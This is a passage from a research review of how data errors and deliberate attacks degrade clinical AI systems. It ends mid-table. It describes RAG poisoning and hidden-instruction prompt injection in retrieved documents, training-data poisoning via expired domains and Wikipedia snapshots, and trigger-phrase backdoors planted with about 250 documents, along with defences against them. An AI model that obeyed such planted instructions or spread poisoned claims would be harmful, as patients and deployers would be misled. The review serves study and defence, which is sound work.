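Random losses barely change what a model would learn, but the targeted losses in the same number of records reverse the relationship, so a model trained on the resulting data would associate high lactate with better outcomes.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast in census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The pipeline included an automatic cleaning tool, and the random errors were the worst of 100 attempts:

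| Maximum share of records with missing values | AUROC after random errors | AUROC after SAVAGE's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

At the 30% and 50% limits, SAVAGE's errors made the model worse than guessing. Two published poisoning attacks, held to the 10% limit, lowered the AUROC only to 0.83 and 0.79. The choice of columns also mattered. At the 50% limit, eight cleaning methods had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.81 when the error patterns used randomly chosen columns, even after SAVAGE tuned the settings. When beam search chose the columns, the AUROCs were between 0.32 and 0.67.

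Tests using errors that experts design by hand can also make a pipeline look safer than it is. On a clean dataset of 905 people in India, some with diabetes, the model had an F1 score of 0.95, a measure that combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. With up to 30% of records affected, an earlier benchmark's handwritten error patterns lowered the score to 0.87, while SAVAGE's pattern lowered it to 0.36. SAVAGE's pattern removed values from the records of people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies.

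SAVAGE's error patterns can depend on the true outcome, unlike the handwritten ones. Zhu and colleagues consider this realistic, and in medicine it sometimes is, because doctors order tests for patients they believe are ill. The census finding is weaker support, because missing values can be predictable and harmless, such as a blank wage for a child. SAVAGE finds the worst case within limits the user sets, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The main experiments also corrupt only the training data, so they are more relevant to a provider building or retraining a model than to a hospital whose laboratory suddenly changes a unit of measurement. The test is practical for that provider. On a 1% sample of 3.2 million mortgage records, a search took less than 20 minutes, and the patterns it found were also harmful on the full data.

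### Clinical text with an invented detail

Researchers also plant errors in text, since language models process notes as well as numbers. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. Examples in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a failure if a model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real.

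Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and all settings. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for the best model, GPT-4o, from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains why language models accept false information. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that they do not reliably refuse requests for medical misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the request as false. However, *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) found no significant correlation between misinformation in a question and the factual quality of long answers.

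The failure rates that Omar and colleagues report also do not measure harm to patients. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that such counts treat an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol as equivalent, although a clinician would act on them very differently. An invented test is also not a typical pipeline fault. A program that compares test names with the laboratory's catalogue would reject serum neurostatin but would accept a lactate of 9 recorded in the wrong unit.

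A larger 2026 study by Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. In one part, doctors inserted a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes, which is closer to an error in an actual record. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, the models were particularly easy to mislead when the false statement used professional clinical language. Medical records are usually written in that style, so models are more likely to accept an error there than the same error on social media. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer systems have since surpassed.

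### Typos, extra spaces and changes of tone

A message can also change form on its way to a model while its medical content stays the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of changes to computer-generated cancer cases and health questions from Reddit. Some changes resembled software faults, such as extra spaces or text entirely in capitals. Others made the patient sound uncertain or dramatic, or changed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, then answered both the original and the altered messages.

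Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also repeated the original messages and subtracted that variation. On average, advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often after an alteration. The increase was 12.9 points for dramatic language, 7.0 for typos and 6.4 for extra spaces. Advice to stay at home, given to patients who needed care, rose by an average of 4.1 points. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed these effects.

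In a separate test on 1,333 written cases, however, typos reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 7.0 percentage points, and extra spaces reduced it by 8.7.

The results for typos and spaces are more reliable than those for tone, because simple text rules produced the typos and spaces. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages to change their tone, and a rewrite can accidentally remove medical information. Llama-3-8B also classified all the advice and was one of the four models tested. Gourabathina and colleagues checked its output by hand, but they list their reliance on it as a limitation.

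Tone can affect clinicians too, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes of gender and style altered language models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. Typos are one of the few errors here with a known frequency in everyday use. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain one.

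### Current models searching for planted errors

Newer models can search a database for errors themselves. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real hospital records, including impossible measurements, contradictory entries and conflicting demographic details. The records filled eight tables with a total of more than 800,000 rows. AI agents that could write and run their own database queries had to find the errors, and passed a task only if they found every required group.

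The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed four of eight tasks. In the runs the researchers reviewed, it checked value ranges, units, duplicates and agreement between tables. It also had the advantage of being told to look for errors. There were only eight tasks and it attempted each once, so its true pass rate on tasks like these could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Progress is fast, however. Opus 5.5 passed 43 of the benchmark's 75 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 5, passed 24.

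A hospital might also use one model to check another. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in 416 records of an agent's work and asked six open-weight models to judge them. When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of the hardest errors to catch, wrongly reported clinical values, by 18 percentage points.

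Combining the judges with a rule-based checker that used the full patient record raised detection to 97%. This fits the theory that catching a plausible wrong value requires information from outside the answer. The checker would lose this advantage if the error were in the patient record.

*MedFabric* (2026) gives two reasons why tests of this general kind can overstate how well detectors work. In many datasets, people wrote the true statements and language models wrote the false ones, so a detector can tell them apart by style. Tests also often give the detector the exact passage it needs to check a statement, whereas a deployed system has to find its own evidence and frequently finds the wrong passage.

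### Whether a second sensor helps

The best experiments on faulty sensors come from research on self-driving cars, which commonly combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 models that detect objects around a car, using inputs altered by 27 kinds of corruption, such as bad weather and sensor noise. Models that used both sensors were more robust, while models that used only a camera were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images.

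A second sensor gave much less protection against a deliberate false signal. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied software that estimates a car's position from GPS, lidar and motion sensors, and added false GPS readings to six recordings of real drives. The attack began with a small constant error, then increased it rapidly when the estimated position started to drift. It succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to push the car off the road and at least 91.3% of attempts to push it into oncoming traffic.

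The software gives more weight to whichever sensor seems more certain. When the lidar estimate was briefly uncertain, the false GPS signal pulled the estimated position away from the true one. The software then rejected the correct lidar readings as outliers. Two disagreeing sensors cannot form a majority, so the outcome depends on the rule for deciding between them. The study used replayed recordings and a capable attacker, and it did not measure how often GPS fails this way by accident.

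### When a model changes the records it learns from

A model can also alter its own future training data. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain warning sign die under usual care. A hospital introduces a model that flags these patients, doctors treat them early, and the death rate falls to 15%. If the hospital then retrains the model on its new records, the model learns that the sign carries a 15% risk. With an alert threshold of 30%, it stops flagging these patients, doctors stop treating them early, and the death rate can return to 40%. The records are all accurate, but they do not show what would have happened without the alerts.

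Vaid and colleagues simulated this loop in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes three scenarios:

- A hospital retrained a model that predicts death on records from the period when the model was in use. After one retraining, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
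- A hospital used a model for kidney injury and then built a new model for death from the resulting records. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

Retraining, the usual remedy for dataset shift, was part of the problem here. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that no updating method preserved the models' performance in every case. Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate their update strategy at each hospital, and that hospitals record how and when predictions influence care. The size of the losses depends on how often clinicians follow an alert and how well the treatment works, and anyone running a simulation has to make assumptions about both.

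Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) later found, in the theoretical paper *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, that a harmful loop can leave a model's measured performance intact. In their example, a model predicts poor results for some patients, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped. Those patients do badly, as the model predicted, so its AUROC can stay high and monitoring it would not reveal the harm.

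### Clinicians as the last check

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to notice a wrong output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works with 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in short written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

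The researchers explained the model's output to half of the clinicians with images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The biased model still lowered these clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points. That drop was 2.3 points smaller than the drop without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the explanations may have helped slightly or not at all.

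In a later trial, doctors trained to use AI still scored lower when its advice contained errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received ordinary advice from GPT-4o on six cases. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six. The first group's diagnostic scores averaged 84.9%, and the second group's averaged 73.3%.

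In both trials, clinicians had correct information about the patient alongside the wrong advice. When an upstream error causes the wrong advice, the clinician may see the same false number the model received, and is then less likely to catch the mistake. The trials also contained far more wrong advice than a useful product would give. In practice, errors might be harder to notice because clinicians see long runs of good advice between them, or easier because clinicians can examine the patient and repeat a test.

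Other experiments give mixed evidence on explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received AI advice in three groups. Two groups saw explanations of the individual prediction, and the third saw figures on the model's general performance. All three groups detected between 60% and 62% of true infections. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that when lay readers of radiology reports and the AI were both wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's error shifted the readers towards the correct answer. An explanation can expose faulty reasoning in this way, but it will look sensible if the model reasons sensibly from a false lactate value.

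Evidence from routine care suggests that many errors get past clinicians there too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, in which a language model commented on clinicians' notes. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final record, where another clinician or model could later treat them as sound. In 118 visits, the tool also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's own first notes, so withdrawing it would have lost this benefit. The study was a review of past records rather than an experiment, and it did not establish how many patients were harmed.

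## Experiments with manipulated documents, in retrieval and in training

An attacker can choose which document to falsify, what to put in it and when to publish it, whereas an accidental fault corrupts whatever data passes through it. Researchers test the effect of such attacks by planting documents either in the collection that a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches or in the text that a model learns from. A document planted in a collection can change answers from the time the deployer's software indexes it until someone deletes it. False training text alters the model itself, so a hospital that has bought the model, for example, can't undo the change by deleting a document.

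Like the experiments with accidental errors, these tests don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Two conditions for a planted document

A planted document changes an answer only if the search program retrieves it and the language model then relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict. A text that only repeats the user's question looks relevant but contains no false answer, while a persuasive false article may not resemble the question closely enough to appear among the top results.

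Zou and colleagues tested three public collections of Wikipedia articles and web pages. For each collection they took 100 factual questions, picked a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The search program then passed the five best matches to a language model, Google's PaLM 2. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's chosen answer:

| Collection | Genuine texts | Planted texts written only to be retrieved | Planted texts written only to mislead | Planted texts that meet both conditions |
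|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 3% | 69% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 6% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 2% | 57% | 91% |

In HotpotQA, texts written only to mislead did just as well because the search program retrieved almost all of them anyway.

The size of the collection offered little protection, because only the texts that reach the model affect the answer. In the Natural Questions test, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model rarely had a genuine text to compare them with. A system that retrieves more texts would be harder to attack. When the researchers retrieved 50 texts per question, only about a tenth were planted, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

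The attacker in these tests knew each question in advance and could add texts to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia or by working for the company that owns the collection. The attacker could not read the collection or query the search program or the language model. Knowing the exact wording of the questions mattered little. When GPT-4 reworded each question before the search, the attack still succeeded for 79% to 93% of the questions.

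The planted texts had almost no effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 of them, and the search program retrieved a planted text for 0.3%, but none of the answers changed. A deployer who tracked average accuracy would therefore see nothing unusual while the system gave a false answer to one question.

Later attacks needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports higher success than earlier attacks.

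### Poisoned medical images and reports

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested systems that help interpret a chest X-ray or tissue slide by finding the most similar earlier image and giving its accompanying text to the model. An attacker often can't predict what a doctor will ask, so the attacker in their tests had seen a sample of the stored images and texts but none of the queries.

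The researchers planted 40 pairs of images and texts, less than 1% of each collection. They altered the images too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the search program matched them with many different patients. In one set of chest X-rays, a planted pair was the top result for 33% of queries and among the top five for 76%.

Across five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78%. The losses varied widely between tasks. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5's score for classifying colorectal tissue fell from 92 to 77 or 69, depending on the search program. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, its score fell by no more than two points. The average also includes queries that retrieved no planted report, so it understates the effect on patients whose queries did retrieve one. On yes-or-no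 questions about a second set of X-rays, GPT-5 scored 73 without the attack and 50 when it received a planted report.

The average loss of 8.78% is not comparable with the 97% success rate in the earlier work. Zou and colleagues counted how often the system gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen for a question known in advance. Yang and colleagues measured the overall decline in quality across questions the attacker had never seen, and the system might not have retrieved any planted item for most of them.

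Yang and colleagues used false claims that a doctor could plausibly make, such as describing a serious finding as moderate, because models with medical knowledge tend to reject or correct blatant errors. They then asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the planted texts in a pool of 200. With 20 planted texts, the students' average F1 score was 0.49, and with two it was 0.09. The second score is partly due to how rare the planted texts were, since a reader who found both but also flagged 42 genuine texts would get the same score. Two students are also too few to establish how well experienced radiologists would do.

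Research on defences has mostly assumed an attacker who knows the question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 works from May 2020 to April 2026. Of the 64 works on attacks, 31 studied attacks on future questions or stored records that the attacker did not know beforehand. Only two of the 56 works on defences addressed such attackers, and both mainly protect confidential records from disclosure. By this count, almost no one had designed a defence for the situation that Yang and colleagues tested.

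### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted document can also contain instructions to the model, such as a line on a web page telling any AI assistant that reads it to recommend a certain brand or to send the user's search history to a stranger. This can work because a language model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence reliably prevents the model from treating a sentence in a document as a command.

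A false fact, such as a wrong drug dose, affects only answers about that drug, while a hidden instruction can make the model refuse to answer, reveal data or take an action unrelated to the question. The danger is greater for AI agents, which can send messages or change records. Some agents also keep a memory of earlier work, and Xu and colleagues describe attacks that plant false entries in it, which then affect later sessions.

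Embedded instructions and false facts also call for different checks. An instruction addressed to an AI system looks out of place in a reference text, whereas a false fact does not. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programs detected such instructions with few false alarms. These instructions are harder to distinguish in medical documents, because guidelines are full of commands such as "stop the drug if potassium rises", which a detector has to recognise as addressed to a clinician.

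Planted instructions work better than false facts in some tests and worse in others. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded for 62% to 93% of questions, less often than false facts. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 100 questions about recent news and planted one passage among the ten that a model received for each question. With Llama 2, a small open model, a hidden instruction produced the attacker's answer for 97% of questions and a false fact did so for 76%. With Mistral 7B, another small model, the instruction succeeded for 66% and the false fact for 80%. Both models are now several generations old.

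### Getting false data into a training set

To poison a model during training, an attacker first has to get corrupted data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a cheap way to do this. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone training a model on one downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some site owners later stop paying for their domain names. Whoever buys an expired name then decides what future downloaders receive from it, even though the list has not changed.

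"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten popular datasets for $60 a year or less, by buying expired domains that the datasets still link to. The researchers bought several of these domains and logged the requests without supplying any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

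Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of replacing images in a dataset of 400 million, working only on a private copy. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, and a model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. They also looked for signs that someone had already used this method and found none.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because many AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits quickly, but a snapshot preserves any false statement that was online when the copying program reached the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker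 well below that figure. Of 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

According to the review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Alber and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens (words and word fragments). According to the same review, standard tests may not distinguish a poisoned model from a sound one. A hospital that tests a model before buying it could therefore miss the problem.

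### How many documents it takes to poison a larger model

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

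The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. They chose a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained each combination three times.

With 100 documents, the backdoor failed. With 250, it worked at every size:

| Model size | Training text | Share of tokens in the 250 poisoned documents | Backdoor |
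|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | Worked |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | Worked |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. An earlier study planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, poisoning the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the length used here, roughly 600 times the number that worked.

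Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the fine-tuning attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

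These results don't establish that 250 documents could poison a current commercial model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues inserted the documents directly, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training text would survive the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe before release. In one experiment, additional training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The results also don't show whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an AI agent, would require more documents.

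Medical misinformation may not follow the same rule. A trigger phrase can be a string that appears nowhere else in the training text, so no clean document contradicts what the model learns about it. A false claim about a common drug is contradicted by thousands of accurate descriptions of that drug, and their number grows with the dataset. The finding by Alber and colleagues does not settle the question, because it gives the amount of misinformation as a share of the training text rather than as a number of documents. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is more than 250, but one person could still produce that many with a language model.

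### Filters for suspicious text

Most proposed defences for RAG act only after documents have entered the collection. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 works on attacks start by poisoning the collection, but only four of the 56 works on defences protect the collection itself. Many of the other defences inspect documents during or after retrieval and remove those that look unusual.

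Such filters did poorly in the main experiments. Zou and colleagues removed duplicate texts, which made no difference because their planted texts all differed. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. A threshold low enough to catch most of the planted texts would have removed a large share of the genuine ones too. Yang and colleagues tried seven filters on one set of chest X-rays. The best compared each image with its accompanying text and reduced the share of queries with a planted item in the top five results from 76% to 58%. The other six left it at 70% or more.

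A defence can also look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. Xiang and colleagues point out that, in AI security, attacks designed for a particular defence have repeatedly defeated it. Xu and colleagues found that few RAG defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. The notable exceptions they name are RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues developed, and RAGShield, which compares numerical claims across sources and over time. They also warn that success rates from different papers can't be ranked, because each paper assumes a different attacker and counts success differently.

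### Approved sources and records of origin

A deployer can restrict the collection to an allow-list of approved sources, such as a national formulary and the hospital's own guidelines. This blocks false pages on unknown websites, however well written, but the system can no longer answer questions that the approved sources do not cover. Xu and colleagues do not report how often this would happen with a realistic list. Tests by Xiang and colleagues give some indication of the extreme case, in which the system retrieves nothing. Llama 2 answered 61% of news questions correctly with retrieved web pages and 2% without them. A system with a good medical list would lose much less accuracy, since most clinical questions do not concern recent news.

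An attacker can get around an allow-list by taking control of a source on it. The work on expired domains shows that a web address can stay the same while its owner changes. Wikipedia and other publicly editable sites have a similar problem. A deployer who approves a source by its address therefore also needs to check that the content still matches what someone approved.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset creators publish a hash for each image so that downloaders can discard any file that does not match. This prevents attackers from substituting images after publication, even if they know about the check. Six of the datasets they examined have since added hashes.

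The researchers had an original copy of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, they found 2.9 million of the images still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Discarding every image that failed the hash check would therefore have removed 62% of those still online, although many had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. A more tolerant comparison would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it.

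Hospital documents would need a different procedure because guidelines are supposed to change. A hash check would reject a legitimate revision until somebody approved it, so the deployer would have to pay for that review or keep using an outdated guideline. The check would also miss false information that was already in a document when somebody approved it, because a matching hash shows only that the document is unchanged.

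For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding back each snapshot so that editors have time to correct it. They estimated that editors revert about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A day's delay would leave about a fifth as many false statements in the snapshot. An attacker could respond by choosing articles that few people read, where errors last longer.

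Provenance can also help after a system has given a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues describe methods that trace the answer back to the passages that caused it, so a deployer can delete them.

### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG limits the influence of any one retrieved passage. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages at once, so a single bad passage can affect how the model uses the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

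Combining the answers from different passages is difficult because correct answers can be worded differently. One version of the method extracts keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least three answers or a fifth of the number of passages that provided an answer, whichever is lower.

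Suppose a user asks for the dose of a drug and the search returns ten passages. Six give 50 mg, three do not mention the dose, and a planted one gives 500 mg. Seven passages provide an answer, so the threshold is 1.4, and a keyword must appear in at least two answers. "50 mg" appears in six and stays, while "500 mg" appears in one and is dropped. If the attacker plants a second passage, "500 mg" passes the threshold and the model has to choose between two doses. One planted passage is enough if the drug is so rare that only three genuine passages mention its dose, because the threshold then falls below one.

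The rule puts a limit on what a planted passage can do, so Xiang and colleagues could calculate for each question whether any passage at all could make the answer wrong. Their results for Mistral 7B on 100 news questions, with one bad passage in ten, were:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69% | 71% |
| Planted false fact | 16% | 72% |
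| Planted instruction | 5% | 72% |
| Guaranteed, whatever the passage contains | None | 38% |

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, the model and the question. It covers far fewer questions than the method answered correctly in the two simulated attacks, because it must hold for any passage an attacker could write. On multiple-choice questions, where the system can take a majority vote, the guarantee covered 71%.

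RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG to produce an answer. Without an attack, it usually changed the accuracy of short answers only slightly, and the largest loss was seven percentage points. The quality of longer texts fell more. When Mistral wrote short biographies, the keyword version of RobustRAG lowered their quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100, and another version lowered it to 71.

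The guarantee disappears when half of the passages are bad. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, which would be half the passages in a system that retrieves ten. The method therefore works well against an attacker who can place one page among the search results, but poorly against one who can publish many. Copies of one false source count as separate votes unless the deployer knows that they share an origin.

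Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. A doctor who asks whether a drug is safe for a particular patient may need one document on the drug's interactions and another on kidney disease. A model that reads them separately could miss the connection. The researchers suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones but leave this to future work.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

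A deployer can also check the model's output, which works whether the false information came from training or retrieval. Alber and colleagues compared the medical claims in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. They flagged the claims that the graph did not support. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 0.857. Together, these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

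The graph is also upstream data, and somebody has to keep it accurate. If it lacks a newly approved treatment, the check will flag correct advice about that treatment. An attacker who knows about the check can also choose false claims that the graph does not cover. For example, the graph might record that antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia, but it has no entry for the severity of pneumonia on one patient's X-ray, which is the kind of judgement that Yang and colleagues falsified.

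### Separating data from instructions

A deployer can defend against hidden instructions by marking where each retrieved document begins and ends and telling the model not to obey anything inside it. Xu and colleagues describe a benchmark, BIPIA, that tested such defences with 250 attacker goals and 25 language models. Other methods scan the retrieved text for instructions before the model receives it. The survey gives no common figure for how much these methods slow a system down or reduce the quality of its answers, because each benchmark uses different conditions.

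Boundary markers and reminders don't guarantee protection, since they are also text that the model may not follow. A deployer can get firmer protection by restricting what the system can do. An assistant that can't send email can't leak a patient's record by email, whatever instructions a document contains, but it also can't send the emails its users want.

None of this helps against false facts, because they contain no instructions to the model.

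## Clinical models followed over time

Researchers measure how much performance a model loses in ordinary use by following it for months or years and comparing its results with its results on stored records. These studies capture unplanned changes, but patients, clinical practice and the pipeline often change together, so researchers can rarely attribute a fall in performance to a single cause.

### The sepsis model that made the problem known

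Epic, the record-system vendor, supplies a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Version 1 used the same fixed formula at every hospital. In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of it on patients at the university's hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the test covered almost 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. The article links the poor result to the COVID-19 pandemic, but these patients were in hospital before it began.

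Other teams got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Some of this spread comes from which predictions the researchers counted. Dutta and colleagues report that one team's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when it counted only the scores from before treatment began. This suggests the model was partly detecting doctors' response to sepsis they had already recognised.

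None of these results isolates a data fault. A model can do badly at a new hospital because the patients differ, the records differ, or the model was already weak.

The pandemic then changed the model's behaviour within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

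Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the model had still produced 953 alerts a day for fewer patients, the share of patients flagged would have risen to 14%. The drop in patients can therefore explain nearly half of the increase in that share, but not the extra alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of those alerts may have been correct. They point out that even a correct alert might not help, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. This was dataset shift, which could have happened even if every record was accurate.

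Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, set out a checklist for recognising and reducing such shifts. They advise a hospital to form a committee that understands both the AI system and its clinical use, and to work with the developer on continuous monitoring. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, who cite that work, sort the causes into four groups:

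- differences between institutions, such as their staffing, instruments and ways of collecting data
- changes in disease, such as an epidemic
- changes in behaviour, such as new payment incentives or clinical practices
- differences in patients' age, sex, ethnicity or income

Pipeline faults belong mostly to the first group. Changes in behaviour can also alter what a record contains while the patients stay the same, for example when a payment rule gives doctors a reason to choose a different diagnosis code.

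### Separating the pipeline's effect from the effect of time

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) found a way to measure how much of a model's performance loss comes from the pipeline. Their model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, then ran it daily from July 2020 to June 2021, covering 26,864 stays. They hid the scores from clinicians so that the model could not influence the outcomes it was predicting.

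As at Stanford, the training data came from a research warehouse and the live data took a different route. The warehouse received information a day to a week after staff entered it, so the researchers built a second route that delivered medications, vital signs and patient locations in under eight hours.

The model had an AUROC of 0.778 on warehouse data from the previous year and 0.767 on live data. These figures differ in both the year and the route by which the data reached the model. To separate the two effects, the researchers waited until the live year ended, then extracted data for the same patients and days from the warehouse. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), where lower is better.

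| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
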